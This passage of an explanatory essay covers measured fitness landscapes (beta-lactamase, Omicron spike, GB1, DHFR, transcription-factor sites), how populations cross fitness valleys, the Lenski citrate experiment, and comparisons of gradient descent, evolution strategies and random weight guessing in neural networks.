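A computer can then simulate adaptive walks on the measured values. A walk starts at some genotype, moves to a fitter neighbour, and repeats until no neighbour is fitter. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of all genotypes that have an accessible path to that peak. Basins can overlap, because a genotype may have accessible paths to several peaks.

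### Five resistance mutations in 120 orders

Bacteria resist penicillin and its relatives with beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks these drugs down. Five mutations in its gene together raise resistance to a newer relative, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance of each (*Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, 2006). The five mutations can occur in 120 orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to raise resistance, which leaves 18 open to selection.

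The mutation M182T shows why selection may not favour the same mutations in every order. Alone, it does not raise resistance, which was 0.063 micrograms of cefotaxime per millilitre with the mutation and 0.088 without it, a difference within measurement error. But in a gene that already has G238S, it raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but modestly less active, so it helps only when there is instability to correct.

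The 18 accessible orders are also far from equally likely. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two of the orders account for half of all outcomes. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution may be largely repeatable. Some of the inaccessible orders contain steps that do not change resistance, and Roy (2009) found in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* that allowing such steps opens more paths.

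This landscape has a single peak, because each of the 31 genotypes below it has at least one mutation that raises resistance. A population that keeps taking such steps always reaches the best combination, so 18 open orders out of 120 do not mean a 15% chance of success. The 102 closed orders make the population's route more predictable but do not stop it from reaching the peak.

### Fifteen mutations in the Omicron variant

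The Omicron BA.1 variant of the COVID-19 virus differs from the original strain by 15 mutations in the part of its spike protein that binds ACE2, the protein on human cells to which the virus attaches. Moulana, Dupic and colleagues (2022), in *Compensatory epistasis maintains ACE2 affinity in SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, measured how tightly all 32,768 combinations of these mutations bind ACE2. The mutations can occur in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, orders, and every order includes at least one step that weakens binding.

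Omicron binds about three times as tightly as the original strain, but about 60% of the intermediates bind less tightly than the original. Several of the 15 mutations help the virus evade antibodies but weaken its binding. Two others, Q498R and N501Y, almost fully offset the loss of binding caused by the five mutations that matter most for evasion. N501Y also reverses the loss of binding that Q498R causes by itself.

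Binding is only part of fitness, so this doesn't mean that the virus crossed a fitness valley. A mutation that weakens binding but helps the virus evade antibodies may well be an advantage overall. Moulana and colleagues also suggest that the variant arose during a long infection, perhaps in a person with a weakened immune system, or in an animal. In either case, selection for tight binding may have been weaker, which would have let the virus accumulate mutations that were too harmful elsewhere.

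### Detours in protein GB1

The two studies above allowed only two versions of each site, the original and the mutated one. Real proteins can have any of 20 amino acids at each site, and passing through one of the other 18 may avoid a step that lowers fitness. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, tested this on GB1, a bacterial protein of 56 amino acids that binds antibodies. They made all 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four sites. As in Keefe and Szostak's experiment with random proteins, each protein was attached to its own RNA, so sequencing the RNA before and after a round of binding gave the protein's fitness.

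They first looked at direct paths, in which every mutation brings the protein closer to the target variant. In 29 cases, a variant with all four sites changed was the only peak among the 16 combinations of old and new amino acids. In each case, between one and 12 of the 24 direct paths to that variant were accessible.

Wu and colleagues examined about 20,000 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis to see whether other amino acids reopened a path. In more than 40% of them, one of the two sites could change to a third amino acid, which made the mutation at the other site beneficial, and later change to the amino acid needed. In fewer than 20%, a mutation at a site outside the pair opened a path and could later be reversed. The whole landscape had 30 peaks, 15 of them fitter than the natural protein. Only 34% of variants had direct accessible paths to all 15, but counting indirect paths like these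 raises the share to 93%.

A single change in DNA can turn an amino acid into only about six of the other 19. When Wu and colleagues imposed this restriction, fewer variants were accessible, but indirect paths still made substantially more of them accessible than direct paths alone. They had too little data on 10,639 variants, so they estimated the fitness of those variants with a statistical model.

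### A rugged landscape with easy climbs

The largest of these landscapes concerns dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs for growth and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine neighbouring DNA letters of its gene, which encode three amino acids. They grew the bacteria in a low dose of trimethoprim, in six parallel cultures, and measured the fitness of 261,382 of the 262,144 possible variants.

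About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that did not work. Papkou and colleagues discarded the non-working variants that had no working neighbour and analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants. Of its 514 peaks, 408 were less fit than the natural gene. The variants at the 74 highest peaks had at least a hundred times the natural gene's resistance to trimethoprim.

Of a million adaptive walks from random starting points, 76.5% ended at one of the 74 highest peaks, even though the landscape has many low peaks where a walk could get stuck. In a more realistic simulation, in which mutants arose and competed within whole populations, 73.1% of populations reached one of the 74 within 100,000 generations.

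Few walks ended at low peaks because few variants had accessible paths to them. The median low peak could be reached from 28 variants, and the median high peak from 93,597, or 69% of the network. Nearly half of the variants had accessible paths to all 74 high peaks. These peaks all have one of two amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle position. The two are chemically similar and have similar DNA codes, and 78% of the walks to high peaks began by acquiring one of them. In effect, most walks took one large step that made the enzyme work and then improved it with smaller ones.

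The accessible share of direct paths nevertheless falls quickly with distance. Among variants that can reach a given high peak, 86% of direct paths are accessible from two mutations away, 39% from four and 1% from nine. But the number of possible mutation orders grows faster than the accessible share shrinks. Two mutations can occur in two orders and nine in as many as 362,880, so 1% can still be thousands of paths, and a population needs only one. Detours mattered much less than in GB1, since the shortest accessible path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 for the shortest path of any kind.

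With so many paths, the outcome is hard to predict. A thousand walks from the same starting variant typically ended at about 30 different high peaks. In the beta-lactamase landscape, by contrast, the destination was always the same and a few routes dominated.

### How general is the DHFR result?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, reproduced the 76.5% almost exactly. They then put back the variants that had been left out and found 4,055 peaks instead of 514. The 74 high peaks had made up 14% of the peaks in the smaller network, and 69.1% of walks on the full landscape reached the highest 14% of its peaks.

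The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the highest 14% of 4,055 peaks is 567 peaks, compared with the original 74. Nearly all the variants that Li and Zhang put back have a broken enzyme, so the full landscape can have only about 116 peaks fitter than the natural gene. Most of the 567 must therefore be less fit than the natural gene. The chance of reaching one of the original 74 from a random point on the full landscape is at most 69%, and could be much lower.

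Most of the extra peaks, however, are probably not real. The broken variants have fitness values like those of genes with stop signals in the middle, so the differences between them are likely measurement error. A variant that scored slightly above its equally broken neighbours by luck counts as a peak, and simulated walks get stuck there. In a real population, selection would hardly favour any of these variants over the others.

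Neither calculation describes what would happen to a population that started far from a working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues linked broken variants only to working ones, so a walk that began at a broken variant repaired the enzyme in its first step. Their figure measures how well selection improves an enzyme that works or is one mutation from working. About 126,000 variants, or 48% of those measured, are not in the network, almost all because they are at least two mutations from any working version. Selection does not reward the intermediate steps across that gap, and the adaptive walks do not test whether evolution can cross it.

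Li and Zhang also corrected a claim about how rugged the smaller network is. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as the 514 in the real one. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among all the variants, they got about 5,900 peaks. Shuffling only the values of the working variants gave about 1,490. The real landscape is therefore much smoother than a random one, which makes the success of the walks less surprising. Walks on model landscapes of the same size, with a similar share of peaks, generally succeeded even more often.

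The success rate also varies widely between landscapes. Li and Zhang compared the full DHFR landscape with five others, including GB1 and the Omicron data. The share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4%, for a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, to 96.9%. The lowest figure is only slightly above the roughly 25% found on landscapes with random fitness values. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, but this did not ensure a high success rate. In Li and Zhang's model landscapes, the number of peaks mattered far more.

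The Omicron landscape is one of those with a high success rate, although none of the 1.3 trillion orders of mutation from the original strain to BA.1 is accessible. A walk succeeds if it reaches any high peak, which is much easier than reaching a particular genotype.

The number of peaks is not always a good guide to whether selection can reach the highest one, either. Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, measured the stability of 1,024 variants of an antibody, covering every combination of changes at ten sites. A mutation at one of the sites changes the effects of mutations at nearly all the others. With that mutation, the landscape has more peaks, yet nearly every starting variant can reach the highest one, compared with very few without it. The extra peaks seem to steer walks in a useful direction, which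 is possible when ruggedness depends on a few influential sites.

The DHFR study shows that most walks can reach high fitness even on a landscape with hundreds of low peaks. But Li and Zhang are right that it doesn't show this is true of genes in general.

### Switches that control bacterial genes

Selection does considerably worse on some short stretches of DNA where proteins called transcription factors bind and turn nearby genes up or down. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, varied eight letters of a site that TetR binds, which gives 65,536 possible versions. They placed each version next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so that stronger binding made the cell dimmer. They then used a machine to sort the cells into 13 groups by brightness, and sequenced each group to find out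 which versions it contained.

Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) also used this method on CRP, Fis and IHF, three transcription factors that each control many genes in *E. coli*, in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*. In all four landscapes, a high peak is a site that regulates the gene more strongly than the natural site does.

| Transcription factor | Versions with reliable data | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling the values | High peaks | Walks that end at a high peak |
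|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TetR | 17,765 (27%) | 2,092 | 2,721 | 58 | 20% |
| CRP | 31,975 (49%) | 2,154 | 2,308 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 (66%) | 2,312 | 2,405 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 (63%) | 2,453 | 2,373 | 199 | 13% |

The TetR landscape has fewer peaks than its shuffled copies, but the other three are hardly distinguishable from random ones by number of peaks. In those three, only 23% to 29% of starting points led to a high peak in any of a thousand walks. Still, almost three times as many walks reached a high peak as on the shuffled landscapes. The test is also strict, because the natural Fis site has a strength of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the strongest version measured, so a walk can end at a fairly strong site and still count as a failure.

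In the TetR landscape, 12% of the versions are peaks, but missing data inflates this share. Each version has 24 neighbours, of which on average only about a third had reliable data. A version counts as a peak if it beats the neighbours with data, even if a missing one is stronger. On a complete landscape with random values, about 4% of versions would be peaks, because each would have a one in 25 chance of beating all 24 neighbours. Westmann and colleagues checked that the gaps did not favour strong or weak sites, but evenly scattered gaps also create false peaks. The comparison with shuffled landscapes is safer because they have the same gaps.

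How a study handles missing data can affect the number of peaks it counts for proteins too. Wu and colleagues counted 30 peaks in GB1 after estimating the missing values, while Li and Zhang counted 182 when they left the missing variants out.

Mutations in the TetR site also interact more than those in most proteins. About 30% of mutation pairs show reciprocal sign epistasis, compared with 12.5% in DHFR, 8% to 22% in other protein landscapes, and about 4.5% in similar sites in eukaryotes, such as yeast and humans. How often selection reaches a dead end therefore depends a good deal on which part of the genome is changing.

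### Noise, environment and the choice of sites

Measurement error tends to make a landscape look more rugged than it is, because a random error can make an ordinary genotype appear to be a peak. In the DHFR experiment, the researchers could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5%, and 11% of pairs of neighbouring genotypes differ by less than that. When they treated such pairs as equally fit, walks still reached the high peaks but took longer. In the TetR landscape, allowing for noise raised the share of successful walks from 20% to between 25% and 37%. The true chances of success are therefore probably somewhat better than the published ones.

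Each of these landscapes also applies to only one environment. Some of the DHFR variants that resist trimethoprim do not resist a chemically modified version of the drug, so populations on different high peaks would fare differently if the drug changed. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review such experiments in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* and note that the same group of genotypes can be hard to cross in one condition and easy in another. They describe fitness "seascapes", in which the peaks and the paths to them move as conditions change.

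A property measured in place of fitness can also mislead, because tighter binding or stronger regulation is not always better for the organism. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* considers selection for an intermediate value of a measured property, such as moderate gene activity. Such selection can produce reciprocal sign epistasis in fitness even where the property itself has no sign epistasis. It can also remove reciprocal sign epistasis present in the property. The four transcription factor landscapes measure how strongly a site regulates a gene, so they describe evolution only where the strongest regulation gives the highest fitness.

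Finally, the experiments vary few sites, and the researchers chose most of them because they were known to matter. The four sites in GB1 account for 12 of the 20 strongest positive interactions between pairs of mutations in that protein, so paths there may be harder to follow than usual. With more sites to vary, a population would have more ways around a dip in fitness. But the rest of each gene keeps its natural sequence. In GB1, 52 of the 56 amino acids never change, and they already fold into a working protein. The walks begin within a few mutations of a working sequence, so their success rates do not apply to a search that starts from an unrelated one.

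## How evolution crosses steps that selection does not reward

An adaptive walk on a measured landscape stops at the first peak it reaches, because it follows one genotype and accepts only mutations that raise fitness. A real population contains many genotypes. Useless and mildly harmful mutations keep arising, and most lineages that carry them soon die out, but occasionally one survives long enough to acquire a second mutation that makes the pair useful. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population crosses a fitness valley (less fit genotypes that separate two fitter ones) without the intermediate genotype becoming common. In sequential fixation, by contrast, the first mutation spreads to the whole population by chance, and the second arises afterwards.

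### How long two mutations take

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak worked out the rate of tunnelling in 2004. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, arrived at nearly the same formula and extended it to wider valleys. Their model has N asexual individuals. The first mutation occurs with probability u per individual per generation and lowers fitness by d, which may be zero. The second occurs at the same rate, and the two together raise fitness by s. Successful double mutants then appear at a rate per generation of about

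- N × u × √(u × s) if the first mutation is neutral;
- N × u × (u × s / d) if it is harmful.

In both formulas, N × u is the number of new carriers of the first mutation in each generation, and the remaining factor is the chance that a new carrier founds a successful lineage. A neutral lineage has about a 1 in T chance of lasting T generations. If it does, it grows to about T members and provides about T² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity succeeds with probability u × s, because the mutation must occur, with probability u, and its first few carriers must avoid dying out by chance, with probability s. Success therefore becomes likely once T reaches 1/√(u × s), and only a fraction √(u × s) of lineages last that long. A harmful lineage rarely grows beyond 1/d members and provides only 1/d opportunities on average.

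Suppose a population has a million members, each of two mutations has a chance of one in 100 million per birth, and the pair together raises fitness by 10%. A new carrier of the first mutation appears about every 100 generations. If the first mutation is neutral, about one such lineage in 32,000 gains the second mutation and spreads, so the average wait is about three million generations. If the first mutation lowers fitness by 1%, about one lineage in ten million succeeds, and the wait is about a billion generations. A single mutation with the same 10% benefit would take about 1,000 generations. If both mutations had to occur in one individual in the same generation, the wait would be about 100 billion generations, a hundred times longer than with the harmful intermediate.

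These formulas hold only when N × u is well below 1 and, for a neutral first step, N is well above 1/√(u × s), which is about 32,000 here. A first mutation counts as neutral if it reduces fitness by much less than 2√(u × s), or about 0.006% in this example, and as harmful if it reduces fitness by much more. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed well, though the error reached about 30% where N × u was close to 1.

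### Why population size matters

Their other formulas cover smaller and larger populations. With the same mutation rate and benefits, the average waits in generations are roughly these:

| Population | One rewarded mutation | Two mutations, the first neutral | Two mutations, the first costing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 110 million | 180 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 200 billion |
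| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 | 13,000 | 1 million |

A population of 1,000 is the worst of the four at crossing the harmful valley. Among 100 individuals, chance can spread a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% through the whole population. Among 1,000, selection nearly always removes it, and too few individuals carry it for tunnelling to make up the difference. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* considers populations that can also take a beneficial mutation that leads to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take it, while smaller and larger ones more often cross the valley.

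This suggests that a large population might cross faster if it were divided into many small groups, an old idea called shifting balance theory. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that division helps significantly only if each group is small enough for sequential fixation. At best, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest group. With 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the fastest would cross the harmful valley in the table after about 500,000 generations, compared with a billion for an undivided population of a million. But the groups need some migration for the successful genotype to spread, and too much migration would swamp a group that is still in the valley.

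Crossing a wider valley need not take much longer if every intermediate is neutral. Weissman and colleagues found that a third mutation lengthens the wait by a factor of about (s/u)^(1/4), which is 56 with these numbers, provided the population is well above two million. If each intermediate reduces fitness by 1%, the factor is d/u, or a million. Search time therefore grows much more slowly with the length of an unrewarded gap for a large population with neutral intermediates than for a search that must make every change at once.

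Weissman and colleagues also argue that populations may often make two-step changes even when one-step improvements are available. In the example, a useful pair of mutations with a neutral first step takes about 3,000 times as long to arrive as a useful single mutation. But there are vastly more possible pairs than single mutations. If useful pairs were more than 3,000 times as common as useful single mutations, and did not share their first mutations, a pair would usually come first. They cite evidence of this in an influenza surface protein, but stress that very little is known about how common useful pairs are.

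### Drift along neutral networks

A neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same observable result and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through the network without losing fitness and end up one mutation away from genotypes that were once several mutations away. The hill climber that succeeded on the Royal Road function similarly accepted changes that left its score the same. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) cite simulations of RNA folding and of gene networks in which neutral changes were often prerequisites for later improvements.

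Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, studied all 16.8 million RNA sequences of 12 letters. The standard folding software assigns them only 47 shapes, so many sequences share a shape. Goldbach and colleagues gave each shape a random fitness and simulated evolution under ten possible rules for which letters pair up. Under the rule that natural RNA follows, more than 80% of populations found the fittest shape.

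However, the sequences are divided very unevenly among the shapes. The 20 rarest of the 47 shapes together account for less than 0.07% of the sequences, and a population is unlikely to come across one of these shapes even if it is the fittest. The model also assumes that sequences with the same shape are equally fit, whereas in real RNA many of the steps within a network would slightly raise or lower fitness.

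### Recombination and gene duplication

Recombination can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that recombination shifts from mostly helping to mostly hindering when the chance of recombination between the two sites is about equal to s, the advantage of having both mutations. In one of their examples, with 100 million individuals and very mildly harmful single mutations, the best rate of recombination made crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population. Much more frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower.

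If recombination is frequent and the single mutations do substantial harm, the waiting time to cross the valley grows exponentially with population size. The rare double mutant mates with ordinary individuals, and its offspring lose the combination before it can spread. For a population of a million, with single mutations that each reduce fitness by 1% and a 10% advantage for the double mutant, the formula gives a wait on the order of e^1,000 generations.

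Gene duplication offers another way around the harm, because one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Li and colleagues review a test of this in *E. coli*, in which Schaerli's group evolved bacteria with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and selected for a different colour. The populations with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently reach the new colour faster. Often mutations disabled one copy before it acquired a new function, because the lack of selection that lets a spare copy change also lets harmful mutations persist in it.

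### Changing environments

A mutation that is harmful in one environment may be neutral or useful in another, so a change of conditions can let a population enter what used to be a fitness valley. Carpenter, Feist and colleagues (2023), in *Have you tried turning it off and on again*, recommend using this effect when breeding microbes in the laboratory, by relaxing selection for a while, switching to a related goal, or even selecting against the desired trait.

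In an experiment on a beta-lactamase gene in *E. coli*, researchers selected some populations for lower antibiotic resistance before selecting them for higher resistance. Resistance in these populations increased four times as much as in populations always selected for higher resistance, because the first stage had moved some of the bacteria to genotypes from which they could climb a different fitness peak. In another experiment, researchers grew a mixture of 4,000 yeast mutants with either carbon or nitrogen in short supply. Under either constant condition, a single mutant came to make up more than half of the population. When the conditions alternated, the most common mutant made up only 3%, which left far more variation for selection to act on. A change of environment helps only if the new conditions favour, or at least tolerate, the particular intermediates that lead to fitter genotypes.

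### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida study, founded 12 populations from a single strain of *E. coli*. Each day the experiment runs, researchers move the bacteria to fresh medium that contains a little glucose and about 12 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population gained this ability, although billions of mutations had occurred in each, according to the abstract of the original 2008 paper, reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. By generation 31,500, bacteria that could use citrate weakly had appeared in one population. Shortly after generation 33,000, stronger citrate users took over and the population grew several-fold.

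The delay may have occurred because the change needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations in that population. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested this by restarting evolution from bacteria frozen at different points in the population's history. He found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 × 10^12 cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, though still very rarely, so earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

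*E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, a DNA duplication put a copy of this gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. This allowed weak citrate use, which further copies and other mutations then strengthened. One of those mutations switched on a second transport protein that lets the cell keep importing citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that the duplication and this second change are enough for full citrate use, but evolution apparently could not take this two-step route without earlier mutations. One of these, in a gene called *gltA*, had helped the bacteria grow on acetate and later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. As in Avida, selection had favoured a component for a reason other than its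 later role.

Blount concluded that innovations like citrate use are "not easily evolved by gradual, cumulative selection". In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) criticize reading the case as a lesson in historical contingency, but they too note that no more citrate users have arisen in the experiment in another 20 years.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then showed that selection may have rewarded the first step. They inserted the switched-on transporter gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history and made each strain compete with a version that lacked it. The gene raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where the ability had evolved and by about 1% in the original ancestor, though the 1% is near the limit of what such competitions can detect.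 It was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations in between, and it lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

On this account, the first step toward citrate use was available from the start, but its benefit was too small to survive competition with mutations that improved growth on glucose. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Weak citrate users could last long enough to improve only after further mutations removed the harm and adaptation slowed down. Selection had therefore partly created the barrier by favoring the mutations with the largest immediate gains. This does not fully explain why Blount found no citrate users among trillions of ancestral cells, since a slightly useful mutation should still have appeared. The ancestor may have needed a rarer mutation to use citrate, or its mutants may have used citrate too weakly for the test to detect.

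## Gradient descent compared with random guessing of weights

The bacteria that came to use citrate did so after more than 30,000 generations, each of which started from the survivors of the one before. Gradient descent also builds each step on the last. After many steps,

final weights = starting weights − learning rate × (sum of all the gradients along the way).

The ten-thousandth step of gradient descent corrects errors that remain after the first 9,999, so applying it to the starting weights would probably achieve nothing. This dependence on earlier steps makes the process cumulative.

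Gradient descent has no latching rule. Developers usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so a single step can raise the loss on the full set. Gains still accumulate because the steps are small and point downhill on average, much as the weasel program kept its score while losing particular letters.

### What the slope is worth

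Gradient descent normally keeps a single set of weights, so unlike an evolving population, it has no minority lineages that could cross a fitness valley by stochastic tunnelling. Without the noise from random batches, it could in principle stay stuck in a local minimum permanently.

The loss is also more finely graded than most rewards in nature. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the loss by 0.69, as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, even though a model at 0.2% would still almost never produce the word. Avida gave no such credit for an output that was nearly EQU.

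The largest difference is that gradient descent computes the slope instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation. The backpropagation algorithm finds the slope for every weight using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Testing each weight separately in a network with a billion weights would require running it a billion times.

For a small step of fixed length, the loss falls in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and the steepest downhill direction. If a network has d weights, the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For a billion weights that is about 0.00003, so a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/30,000 as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it increases the loss. The best of 1,000 random steps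 typically has a cosine of only about 0.0001.

This comparison is a little unfair to random changes because it fixes the length of the step. Adding noise of size σ to every weight produces a step of total length σ√d, so the √d cancels and the network moves about σ along the steepest direction, however many weights it has. It also moves about σ in each of the other d − 1 directions, without any benefit. The random change has to be tiny if this extra movement damages the network, as copying errors damage the weasel phrase, but it can be much larger if most directions hardly matter.

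### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms from the 1970s, estimate the slope from random changes. The basic version makes N copies of the current weights, adds different random noise to each, scores the copies and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (score × noise),

where a copy's score counts as positive if it is above the average of the N copies and negative if it is below. Unlike in the weasel program, a bad copy is useful too, because the update moves away from its noise. While the steps are small, the update has a cosine of about √(N/d) with the steepest direction. With 30 copies and a billion weights that is about 0.00017, nearly three times the figure for the best of the 30 copies alone.

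Until recently, researchers had applied evolution strategies only to networks with up to a few million weights, typically using 10,000 or more copies per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of language models with up to eight billion, using only 30 copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target (for instance, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). With evolution strategies, a model with three billion weights improved from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best of three setups using reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model on scores, reached 32.5%. A model with seven billion weights started at 31.2% and reached 66.8% with evolution strategies and 55.1% with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for every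 model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each, so the tuning did not favour evolution strategies. However, the comparison covers only one kind of puzzle.

A later paper, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), covers models with up to 32 billion weights. It reports that models trained by evolution strategies get at least one of several attempts right more often than those trained by reinforcement learning. The method takes a lot of computation, as *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. It is also unclear how much a model forgets during training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one finding of forgetting came from a single model, a small training set and one test.

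Surprisingly, 30 randomly perturbed copies of a model are enough to guide updates to its billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues started from models that gradient descent had already trained on large amounts of text. The most likely explanation is that changing the weights in most directions hardly affects a model that already works, so the noise does little harm.

### Whether guessing can find weights that fit

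Guess-and-check, the single-step counterpart of gradient descent, draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training examples. It may never find weights that fit, or the weights it finds may do badly on new examples. Researchers have mostly debated the second problem, but the first rules the method out in practice.

If randomly drawn networks labelled pictures at random, one in 65,536 would get 16 two-way labels right, and one in 4.3 billion would get 32 right. With ten possible labels, one in 10^30 would get 30 pictures right. Random networks do not label exactly at random, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of pictures. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, therefore used only two classes of picture at a time, with at most 32 training examples for handwritten digits and 24 for colour photographs.

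Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that weights drawn from the starting distribution of a small language model, Pythia 31M, would behave almost exactly like the trained model. Their estimate was one in a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. It leaves out equally good networks outside the region around that one, and their method tends to underestimate the probability. Neither correction is likely to make random guessing feasible on any computer.

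### Whether such weights would generalize

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training examples in countless ways, many of which give poor answers on new examples. Gradient descent usually finds one that does well. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed that gradient descent needs no special preference for weights that generalize. Their volume hypothesis is that these weights take up far more of the space of possible weights than the others that fit, so any reasonable method that finds a fit will usually find a good one. They reported that random guessing, repeated until the weights fit the training examples, did as well as stochastic gradient descent on new examples when the training set was very small.

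Peleg and Hein traced this match to the unusually large weights from which Chiang and colleagues had started SGD. Large weights give extreme outputs, so once the network labelled every training example correctly, the loss was already close to zero, the gradient nearly vanished and training stalled. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 networks trained on 16 images to tell the digit 0 from 7. Guess-and-check got 82.8% of new images right. SGD got 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from standard ones. When they ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had fitted to the examples, nearly all the networks improved. Good solutions were thus a small minority of those that fit the training images, at least with so few images.

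Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked what happens with more data. Direct guessing was out of the question, so they used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm wanders through the networks, flipping a few weights at a time and favouring combinations it has seldom visited, and works out from its visits how common each one is. (It reaches networks that fit by small changes, which is how it gets to places that independent draws would not.) The longest run took 645 hours. For the basic network and ten handwritten digits, the results were:

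| Training images | Most common test accuracy among networks that fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also generally shrank in their other networks and on a second set of images, which showed clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data grow. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a study of larger training sets, in which typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as those trained with SGD.

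The trend is less clear in the error rates. With 30 training images, the typical fitting network in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Six hundred images is also a small training set, and three sizes are too few to show whether the gap ever closes.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that ReLU networks, a common type, nearly always compute simple functions when their weights are random. Complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which gradient descent can find but random sampling is unlikely to hit. A random network that happens to fit the data is therefore likely to fit it in a simple way, which is a theoretical reason to expect some generalization.

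Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this. They consider a ReLU network with D layers of W units each, and suppose that a smaller network, with d layers of w units, could explain the data. They then choose the large network's weights at random from all those that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most about

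w × d × W × D / n.

The proof uses the fact that a large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways. With enough examples, these imitations far outnumber the networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. The result still holds when some of the training labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang say that choosing weights at random in this way is not feasible in practice, so their theorem is about whether the weights would generalize, not whether anyone could find them.

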